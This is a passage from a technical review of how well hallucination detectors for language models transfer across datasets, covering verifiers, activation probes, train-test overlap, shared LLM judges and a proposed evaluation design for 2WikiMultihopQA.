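If a fraction p of the examples are hallucinated, a detector that flags every example has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.519 here. Osiris scores only 0.008 higher. If 36% of the examples were hallucinated, flagging all of them would score 0.529, slightly better than Osiris.

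Shan and colleagues emphasise that Osiris has higher recall than GPT-4o, and argue that reviewers could save time by reading only the flagged responses, though that would still mean reading nine out of ten. They also acknowledge that its precision did not improve as much as its recall, and that a detector trained on Wikipedia text performs poorly on specialised subjects.

Training raised the 7B model's recall by 27 percentage points, but it also raised the share of sound responses flagged by about 34 points. Keeping the original model's flags and also flagging a random 82% of the responses it had passed would match Osiris's recall, with a precision of 0.356 compared with Osiris's 0.366. Training on MuSiQue therefore made the model much more likely to flag a response, but there is almost no evidence that it made the model better at telling hallucinated responses from sound ones.

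The model may still have learned something useful. Shan and colleagues report only one precision and one recall for each model, with no AUROC, so a stricter cut-off might have worked better. They also don't give separate scores for the three tasks. The false alarms may have arisen because the hallucination-free examples in training were short answers taken from a dataset, whereas a hallucination-free RAGTruth response may paraphrase its source for a hundred words.

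Better detection on RAGTruth is possible. Niu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on RAGTruth's own training responses, and it reached an F1 of 0.787 on the test set. Osiris provides no evidence that training on MuSiQue transfers to RAGTruth.

### Probes that recognise the task

Flagging every business description in RAGTruth as hallucinated, and nothing else, gives a recall of about 0.62 and a precision of about 0.64. The resulting F1 of 0.63 is higher than that of either Osiris or GPT-4o. A detector can therefore do well on the combined test set by recognising which task a response comes from.

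Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that this rule also rivals published detectors that use activations. Its AUROC on responses from Llama-2-7B is 0.712, compared with published scores of 0.704 for the SAPLMA probe and 0.733 to 0.746 for two versions of *ReDeEP* (2024). ReDeEP combines measures of how strongly a model attends to the supplied text and how much its learned knowledge seems to change its predictions.

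ReDeEP scores much lower within each task than it does overall. The first version has an AUROC of 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395, worse than guessing, on descriptions. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a simple probe on Llama-2-7B's activations to detect whether the prompt contained JSON. Its AUROC was 1.0, so a probe can easily find information about the task.

They then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of mostly single-hop questions about Wikipedia passages. Each model generated its own answers, and Llama 3 70B labelled them by comparing them with the reference answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-7B. Two of the detectors are standard classifiers trained on its activations. The last uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as many features, few of which are active at once.

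| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.485 |

All five detectors were trained or tuned on RAGTruth, and on SQuAD they perform close to chance. Part of the drop may come from the labels meaning different things. A RAGTruth response is labeled hallucinated if any detail lacks support, while a SQuAD answer is labeled hallucinated if it disagrees with the reference answer. But a wrong answer to a question about a passage is usually unsupported too, so a probe that had learned to detect missing support should have kept some of its advantage over chance.

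The tasks within RAGTruth share the same annotators and the same definition of hallucination. Logistic regression trained on one task and tested on another had an AUROC between 0.446 and 0.560. However, it reached only 0.556 to 0.601 even on the task it was trained on, so it was already close to chance (0.5). SAPLMA trained on summaries scored 0.653 on descriptions, a modest exception to the paper's conclusion that these methods do no better than chance on new data.

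The third test used Dolly (AC), a collection of summaries, answers and extracted information that three annotators labelled for *ReDeEP*. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.622 when its settings came from Dolly and 0.501 when they came from RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.754 with RAGTruth settings to 0.723 with Dolly settings. This small drop may overstate how well the settings transfer, because much of any overall score on RAGTruth may come from recognising the task.

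Dubanowska and colleagues say that their results do not rule out transfer, and that a method might work on particular pairs of datasets or for a narrower kind of hallucination, such as false statements. They trained none of the probes on multi-hop questions and did not test any text-reading verifier across datasets, so the study provides little evidence about whether a verifier trained on MuSiQue would transfer.

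### Probes refitted for each task

Probes do better when retrained for each kind of text. *OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including HotpotQA and RAGTruth. It splits each dataset into training, validation and test portions, and uses GPT-4o-mini to label new responses from the models under study.

With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA has an AUROC of 0.81 on question answering, 0.78 on RAGTruth, 0.67 on news summaries and 0.93 on calls to software tools. Its AUROC on RAGTruth ranges from 0.70 to 0.78 across four models, well above the near-chance scores in PARALLAX. These results suggest that activations contain useful information about errors in many settings. However, the probe for RAGTruth was trained on RAGTruth examples, so the results do not show that a single trained probe works in every setting.

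The best method also depends on the model. PRISM, which uses a prompt to make hallucination easier to detect from the model's activations, scores 0.80 on RAGTruth with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.62 with Llama-3.2-3B. MIND, which also uses activations, scores 0.65 and 0.63 with the two Llama models but 0.79 and 0.84 with two Qwen3 models. A developer would therefore need labelled examples from the intended task and model even to choose a probe.

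### Verifiers that held up

The best evidence for multi-hop training comes from verifiers. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier partly on 14,646 examples from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They turned each question and its answer into a statement. The Cecil question, for example, would become "The 5th Earl of Exeter was the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl".

The unsupported examples from HotpotQA were made by keeping the statement and having GPT-4o remove a necessary fact from the passages. Those from MuSiQue came from its unanswerable questions. Osiris's unsupported training examples were made by changing the answer instead. When the statement stays the same and the passages change, the statement's wording gives little clue to the label, so a detector is more likely to learn to use the passages.

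The test was LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven human-labelled collections, including RAGTruth. Detectors judge whether each sentence is supported, and are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences they accept and the share of unsupported sentences they reject. A detector that flags every sentence therefore scores 50%.

| Detector | Average of eleven collections | RAGTruth |
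|---|---|---|
| FactCG | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| MiniCheck, same base model | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 84.3% |

Osiris's scores correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 53% on RAGTruth. It classified whole responses instead of sentences, so the comparison with FactCG is rough, but the gap is large. FactCG also had an advantage, because Lei and colleagues used labelled validation examples to choose a separate cut-off for each collection. A user with a new kind of text and no labels could not do this.

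HotpotQA and MuSiQue also contribute little to FactCG's accuracy. Lei and colleagues trained it on MiniCheck's data and a second multi-hop set, which they built from ordinary documents, as well. Removing the HotpotQA and MuSiQue examples lowered average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the base model, while removing both multi-hop sets lowered it by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The detector seems to learn much the same thing from either set, so one can largely replace the other. Lei and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

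Some researchers argue that ordinary text needs multi-hop checking. By their count, 49% to 57% of the supported sentences in RAGTruth involve two or more connected facts, compared with 29% of MiniCheck's synthetic claims. But they use "hop" more loosely than the question-answering benchmarks do. A sentence giving a restaurant's location, opening hours and parking would count as three hops because they all concern the same restaurant, even though a reader could check each fact separately.

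Lei and colleagues also tested more directly whether verifiers check for support. They took claims about Wikipedia topics that needed at least two sentences of evidence, then deleted one of those sentences from the document. A good verifier should accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. Of the claims it accepted at first, FactCG rejected 45% to 54% after the deletion, depending on the base model, compared with 34% to 38% for MiniCheck. Training on multi-hop data evidently made the verifier more sensitive to missing evidence, but it still accepted about half of these claims after the deletion.

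### Where multi-hop training helps

Seo and colleagues used their corrected set of fact-checking claims to test whether multi-hop data helps. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 57,000 general inference examples and another on the same examples plus 25,200 synthetic multi-hop ones. They call the second verifier ClearCheck.

A language model wrote the multi-hop claims by linking facts from several Wikipedia articles. To make a claim unsupported, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed a detail. The table gives F1 averaged over supported and unsupported claims.

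| Test claims | General examples only | With multi-hop examples |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer: multi-hop claims | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| CoverBench: complex claims, some about tables | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| SciFact: scientific claims | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Eleven collections, including RAGTruth | 80.8 | 81.1 |

HoVer's claims come from HotpotQA, so the gain there may partly reflect the text's similarity to the training data. The gain on CoverBench is better evidence of a general skill, because that benchmark includes financial tables and JSON data, unlike linked Wikipedia articles. But the extra data made almost no difference on the eleven collections of more ordinary model output.

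Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck both to give a verdict directly and to write out its reasoning first. When they trained a version on verdicts alone, its overall F1 fell from 83.8 to 80.9, about the same as when they left out the multi-hop examples. A developer who adds multi-hop claims with only right-or-wrong labels may therefore gain little.

Even ClearCheck, a small verifier trained on multi-hop data, did worse than OpenAI's o1, a general model that had an overall F1 of 88.7 when prompted with nine worked examples. ClearCheck does cost less to run.

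Training on real errors can also carry over to other kinds of text, even without multi-hop questions. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about Wikipedia articles from memory, and GPT-4o marked the wrong words. They trained a small text model on the English part of the resulting dataset, PsiloQA, and separately trained the same model on RAGTruth's human-marked answers to questions.

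On the English part of Mu-SHROOM, another benchmark with human labels, the model trained on PsiloQA had an average precision of 70.2 and the one trained on RAGTruth had 46.5. Average precision summarises precision across all cut-offs, here for marking individual characters. On HalluEntity, a set of biographies, the scores were 56.3 and 40.9. Both models did poorly on a third benchmark, FAVA-Bench.

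Human labels evidently did not guarantee better transfer. But PsiloQA has about 23,000 English examples, compared with 5,034 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that size may explain the difference. The largest gain was also on Mu-SHROOM, the benchmark that most resembled the training data, since its answers came from the same models as PsiloQA's.

### Why verifiers and probes may transfer differently

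A verifier has the same task, comparing a claim with its evidence, whether the claim comes from a summary or an answer, and its base model has already learned a lot about language. A probe's input mixes information about support with information about the task, the format and the model's confidence, so a probe that relied on the task information in training can fail when the task changes.

Verifiers can fail on new text too. Mo and colleagues' classifier, trained on MuSiQue, flagged 0% of hops on 2WikiMultihopQA until they retrained it. The cut-off may have been part of the problem. If a detector still ranks hallucinated responses above sound ones, a few labelled examples from the new source are enough to choose a better cut-off. A new cut-off would not help the probes that Dubanowska and colleagues applied to SQuAD, because an AUROC near 0.5 means that the probes ranked responses about as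 well as chance.

The contrast between verifiers and probes is still uncertain because the studies trained them on very different amounts of data. FactCG was trained on several large collections. RAGTruth has only 2,515 training responses from each model, so the probes for Llama-2-7B had far fewer examples, all from three tasks. A fairer comparison would train a verifier and a probe on the same MuSiQue answers, then report each one's AUROC on each RAGTruth task.

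## What a score means when training and test data share a source

Kwon and colleagues trained SAFE's verifier on questions from three multi-hop datasets and tested it on other questions from the same three. A detector could do well on such a test because it can follow reasoning, or because it has learned features common to both sets of questions. Readers therefore need to know what the training and test data share to judge how much a score means.

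### Levels of sharing

The table lists five things that training and test data can share. The examples for repeated facts and templates use a hypothetical detector trained on injected errors and tested on the question about the 7th Earl of Exeter's paternal grandfather.

| Shared between training and test | Example | What a detector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or facts | A training question asks for the paternal grandfather of the 8th Earl, the 7th Earl's brother. Both questions use the fact that the 6th Earl was the son of the 5th. | The fact itself, so that it can reject "4th Earl" without reading the passage |
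| Templates and relations | "Who is the paternal grandfather of ...?" appears in both sets, with different people. | To reject any man with a different surname, such as Sir John Brownlow |
| Encyclopedia | Both sets use opening sections of Wikipedia biographies. | The stock phrases in which Wikipedia states who someone's parents were |
| Language model | One model writes the training errors and labels the test answers. | That model's habits, including its mistakes |
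| Memory | The detector's base model read Wikipedia before anyone trained it as a detector. | Nothing new, but it may already know that an answer is false |

These advantages largely disappear when a company runs the detector on its own contracts or medical notes.

### Repeated facts in 2WikiMultihopQA

Ho and colleagues do not describe any step to keep entities, facts or templates from 2WikiMultihopQA's training data out of its test data.

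In *Iteratively Prompt Pre-trained Language Models for Chain of Thought*, Wang, Deng and Sun (2022) measured the resulting overlap. They were training a model to recall facts from memory, so repeated facts could have inflated their results. The official test answers are private, so they used the public development questions and counted how many of each question's evidence triples also occur in the training set.

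| Share of a question's facts found in training | Full training set | Random 10% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% of questions | 71.4% |
| Some | 34.1% | 27.0% |
| All | 29.8% | 1.6% |

With the full training set, almost two thirds of the development questions repeat at least one training fact. The questions themselves may still be new, because the two facts behind a question may come from two unrelated training questions. The count also misses looser connections. If a training question used the 6th Earl's date of birth and a development question used his father's identity, the two would share a person and a passage but no fact.

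Wang and colleagues trained on the 10% sample, partly to save computing time. To test how much a model could learn from those questions alone, they erased a language model's knowledge by resetting all its parameters to random values, then trained it as usual. The facts it then produced included the correct answer for 37.5% of questions, compared with 60.6% for the intact model. But many 2WikiMultihopQA questions name both possible answers, so a model can include the right one by copying both names. When the answer did not appear in the question, the reset model produced it 3.8% of the time and the intact model 35.4%.

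Repeated facts therefore helped little with the small sample. The full training set has far more overlap, so the same control might give a higher figure there. A detector that can read the passages also has less need to memorise facts than a model answering from memory. A detector could still benefit from the overlap, but measuring the benefit would require comparing its scores on questions with and without repeated facts.

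### Why another multi-hop dataset is only partly independent

Training on 2WikiMultihopQA and testing on HotpotQA or MuSiQue changes the questions, but the datasets are still related. Ho and colleagues based 2WikiMultihopQA's comparison templates on HotpotQA's training questions, so both contain the same kinds of comparison. All three also take their passages from Wikipedia, and the same person or film can appear in more than one.

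Shortcuts can also carry over from training data to test data. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions by copying words from a passage, most of them trained on SQuAD. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. A large drop in accuracy from the first group to the second meant that a model relied on the shortcut.

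They then trained a separate RoBERTa-Large model on each of six datasets. The model trained on SQuAD lost an average of 3.2% of its accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts did not work. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15.3% and 16.2%, although they had not learned from SQuAD. The same shortcuts must therefore have worked in their own training data.

Testing on a different dataset did not reliably show how much a model relied on these shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues ranked the SQuAD models by accuracy on each dataset and compared each ranking with one based on how little the models relied on shortcuts. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The value was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation questions but only 0.09 for Natural Questions, so accuracy on Natural Questions was almost unrelated to shortcut use.

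These results apply to multi-hop hallucination detectors only by analogy, because none of the six datasets is a multi-hop benchmark and the models answered questions instead of detecting hallucinations. But the three multi-hop datasets are at least as closely related to each other as those six are, so shared shortcuts are plausible.

A poor result on a related dataset is easier to interpret than a good one. Mo and colleagues' MuSiQue classifier failed on 2WikiMultihopQA even though both datasets use Wikipedia, which makes the failure more striking. A success would have been less impressive for the same reason.

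### One model as filter, teacher and judge

SAFE used gpt-oss-120b to remove test questions that the model could not verify, to write the errors that trained the verifier, and to judge the generators' final answers. If gpt-oss-120b consistently missed a type of error, the verifier could learn to miss it too, and neither the filtering nor the judging would reveal the problem.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* how much a shared judge can distort a score. They tested a detector made from a language model, a prompt and three worked examples. Its F1 was 0.692 against human labels, but 0.929 against labels from an LLM judge with a very similar prompt. The judge's labels were only 74.9% accurate, so the higher score mostly shows that the detector and the judge made the same mistakes.

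The task of SAFE's judge was easier than this, because it only compared short answers with gold answers. Even so, Kwon and colleagues regraded all the outputs with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different developer. The table shows the results averaged over the five generators and three datasets.

| Judge | No verification | With SAFE's verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7% | 85.6% | 8.9 points |
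| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.2% | 85.0% | 11.7 points |

The gain is larger with the independent judge, so favourable bias in gpt-oss-120b's scoring cannot explain it. Exact match, which needs no judge, also rose from 48.9% to 61.5%. Some of that rise may be due to formatting, because the verifier's feedback to the generator sometimes specified what form the answer should take.

The second judge's results also suggest an error in the paper's main results. There, Llama-3.1-8B has an accuracy of 74.3% when it checks its own steps. Its accuracy was 56.2% under the second judge and 56.7% on a separate sample of 300 questions from the experiment on teachers. The figures in the main results are very close to those for Gemma-3-12B, so they may be a copying error. If they are, self-verification did more harm than the published average suggests, but the comparison between SAFE and no verification would not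 change.

To test whether the verifier merely inherited a strong teacher's abilities, Kwon and colleagues had the smaller gpt-oss-20b write the training data. They tried the new verifier with three generators on 300 questions. Average accuracy was 76.0% without verification, 83.4% with the new verifier and 87.2% with the original one, so the new verifier achieved about two thirds of the original's gain.

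This shows that the method does not depend entirely on the larger teacher. However, the two teachers belong to the same family and may share blind spots, and the rest of the pipeline stayed the same. Using a teacher from another developer would have been a stronger test.

Another experiment gives further evidence that the verifier helped largely by planning, a skill it seems to have learned from its teacher. Three of the generators averaged 81.4% accuracy when the verifier's feedback covered only what was wrong with a step, and 85.6% when it covered only what to do next. The second figure is almost the same as with both kinds of feedback.

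Neither check addresses the filter, because every test question still had to pass gpt-oss-120b's audit, but the filter's effect on the average gain is probably small. It removed 14.2% of MuSiQue's validation questions, the largest share of the three datasets. The verifier improved accuracy on the remaining questions by about 12 points. Even if the verifier had made no difference on the removed questions, the gain on the full set would have been about 10 points (12 × 0.858). The filter would matter more if the verifier lowered accuracy on the removed questions, for example by rejecting correct steps that gpt-oss-120b had also failed to identify as correct.

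### Answers without the evidence

Language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, so they may be able to answer a multi-hop question without the passages. Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage per question, and three generators still answered an average of 44.9% of questions correctly (37% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 55% on HotpotQA and 43% on MuSiQue). When the verifier could search for the missing evidence, overall accuracy rose to 85.8%.

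Memory is only one explanation for the 44.9%. About half of 2WikiMultihopQA's questions are comparisons, most with two possible answers, so guessing could account for about 25 of the 37 points. The remaining passages may also contain the missing fact or make the answer easy to guess. Running the same generators on the questions without any passages would help separate memory from clues in the passages.

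Tao and colleagues found even less dependence on the evidence in stronger models. When they removed the supporting sentences from one passage at a time in 2WikiMultihopQA, the average accuracy of three models fell from 88.6% to 74.5%. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text left accuracy at 89.1%, so shorter input alone does not explain the drop.

The behavioural necessity rate summarises such results. It is the share of a question's deletions that make a model answer wrongly, averaged over the questions the model answers correctly with all the evidence. Suppose a model gets the Cecil question right with all the evidence, and still gets it right without the sentence about the 7th Earl's father, but gets it wrong without the sentence about the 6th Earl's father. That question contributes 0.5. The average rate was 17.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 16.6% on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue.

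A label based on the gold answer marks a memorized answer as sound even when the passages do not support it, as in the question about where a composer died. The detector may also have memorized the relevant facts. A verifier whose base model was trained on text about the Cecil family could reject "4th Earl" from memory and appear to have checked the passages. It would lose this advantage on documents that were not in its base model's training data.

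### Benchmarks with invented facts

One way to stop models from using memory is to replace the facts. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) did this with MuSiQue, using a language model to replace each intermediate and final answer with a fictional one and rewrite the gold passages to match, while keeping the questions the same. For the Cecil question, the passages would give the 7th Earl an invented father and grandfather. The answer "5th Earl" would then be true in the real world but wrong according to the passages.

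They also added false paths. A three-hop question gets three, one leaving the correct path at each hop. The entities on these paths are of the right type, so a model that looks for any person or any city can easily choose a wrong one.

The table gives exact match for two of the models Yun and colleagues tested.

| Evidence supplied | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real gold passages | 59.1 | 35.0 |
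| Passages with invented facts | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Invented facts and false paths | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| Question only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros confirm that the models could not recall the invented answers. The drop of 8 to 10 points after the facts changed may have several causes. The models could no longer use what they remembered, and what they remembered now contradicted the passages. The rewritten passages may also have been less clear. The effect of the false paths on Gemini is uncertain because the paper's main results list Gemini's score on the complete test as 44.3 instead of 47.7.

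REALHOP, Tao and colleagues' benchmark, also replaces the entities named in the question, so a model has no real facts about them to contradict. In one example, Harbor Museum displays a manuscript written by the son of an invented man called Evan Hale. The text also describes Hale's nephew, whose manuscript is in West Museum. Someone who looked only for a museum would find two, and would have to work out which writer was Hale's son to choose between them.

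On 790 rewritten MuSiQue questions, the necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with all the evidence was still between 68.5% and 83.5%, so the questions remained answerable. On a sample of 73 questions, Tao and colleagues separated the effect of the new entities from that of the false paths:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy with all evidence | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 23.3% |
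| Invented entities | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Invented entities and false paths | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The version with invented entities also splits some facts into two statements that a reader has to combine, so the change in names may not explain the whole rise to 57.9%. Even in this version, the models still gave the right answer after about 42% of deletions. They could not have remembered invented people, so they must have used clues in the remaining text, such as there being only one museum. Invented facts therefore need to be combined with plausible alternatives.

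Both groups tested models that answer questions, so neither result shows how a hallucination detector would perform. But the same method would make a good detector test. In a Cecil question rewritten in the style of CRiT-QA, a detector that used its memory instead of the passages would wrongly accept "5th Earl". The test would still need a text-only baseline, because Yun and colleagues warn that passages written by a language model may have a recognisable style.

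### A study design for 2WikiMultihopQA

To test whether a verifier trained on 2WikiMultihopQA can detect reasoning errors in general, a researcher can use the following design, which separates the main things that training and test data can share.

To split the roughly 180,000 questions with public answers by entity, the researcher first assigns 60% of the entities that have their own gold passages to training and the other 40% to testing. A question goes into the training set if all its gold passages are about training entities, and into the test set if all are about test entities. The researcher discards mixed questions.

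If the entities were assigned independently, a question with two gold passages would enter the training set with probability 0.6², or 36%, and the test set with probability 0.4², or 16%. For bridge-comparison questions, which have four gold passages, the probabilities are 13% and 2.6%. With the dataset's usual mix of question types, this would give about 56,000 training questions and 24,000 test questions, and fewer than 1,000 of the test questions would be bridge-comparison questions. More than half of the data would be lost, but the training set would still be much larger than SAFE's. Assigning related entities, such as a director and their films, to the same set would keep more of the data. The researcher should also replace any distractor in the training set that is about a test entity.

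**Split by template.** The researcher then removes some relations from training, such as every question about a place of death. Removing only one wording is not enough because the same relation could appear in another template. If the researcher also sets aside some questions about training entities, the result is four test sets. In these examples, the training data includes the Cecil family and questions about grandfathers, but not the Gore family or questions about places of death.

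| | Relation used in training | New relation |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity used in training** | Who is the paternal grandfather of the 8th Earl of Exeter? | Where did the 7th Earl of Exeter's father die? |
| **New entity** | Who is the paternal grandfather of the 2nd Earl of Arran? | Where did the 2nd Earl of Arran's father die? |

A drop in AUROC from the top row to the bottom would suggest that the detector had learned facts about particular people. A drop from left to right would suggest that it had learned particular kinds of question. Some relations are harder than others, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with different relations left out.

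One model should write the injected errors, another should label the sampled ones, and a third should serve as the detector's base, ideally all from different developers. Each training question should have both a sound and a faulty reasoning chain.

As baselines, the researcher trains one classifier on the questions alone and another on the reasoning steps alone, and reports their AUROC next to the verifier's on all four test sets. The researcher can also run the verifier without the passages. If it still detects most errors, it is probably relying on memory or on the style of the steps. A version of the test set with invented names would help distinguish between these two explanations.

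To audit the labels, two people can each check the same random sample of 400 test labels, including labels for correct answers. If they find 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. At the four minutes per response that Yadav and colleagues needed for MuSiQue, the audit would take about 53 hours of combined work.

One way to test a detector on natural errors from another source is to use TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built from questions and reference texts in five existing datasets. The sources include medical documents, web searches and Wikipedia. Three language models answered the questions, and people labelled each sentence by whether the text supported it. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination. Individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after training, so Chen and colleagues collected two to six votes per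 sentence. They also put all answers based on the same text in the same split.

Natural errors were hard to detect even for a detector trained on the same source. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on HaluEval and TRIVIA+ and tested each detector on data from its own training source. F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where the errors were written deliberately, but 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors were natural and flagging every answer would give about 0.52.

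The researcher should report results for each part of TRIVIA+ separately. Good performance on the medical documents would be better evidence of a general skill than good performance on the Wikipedia questions, which a detector might partly answer from memory. A researcher who also trained on RAGTruth should interpret results on the web-search part cautiously, because the web-search questions in both benchmarks come from the MS MARCO dataset.

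Text length also affects scores. The fine-tuned detector's F1 on TRIVIA+ fell from 0.725 for texts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000. A verifier trained on short Wikipedia summaries might therefore fail on TRIVIA+ because the texts are long, even if it could recognise the same errors in shorter texts.

TRIVIA+ labels show whether the text supports each sentence, but not whether one step of reasoning follows from another. To test the reasoning steps, the researcher could use the 1,440 model responses that Yadav and colleagues' annotators labelled. Those responses answer questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so the researcher would have to keep the entities in them out of the training set.
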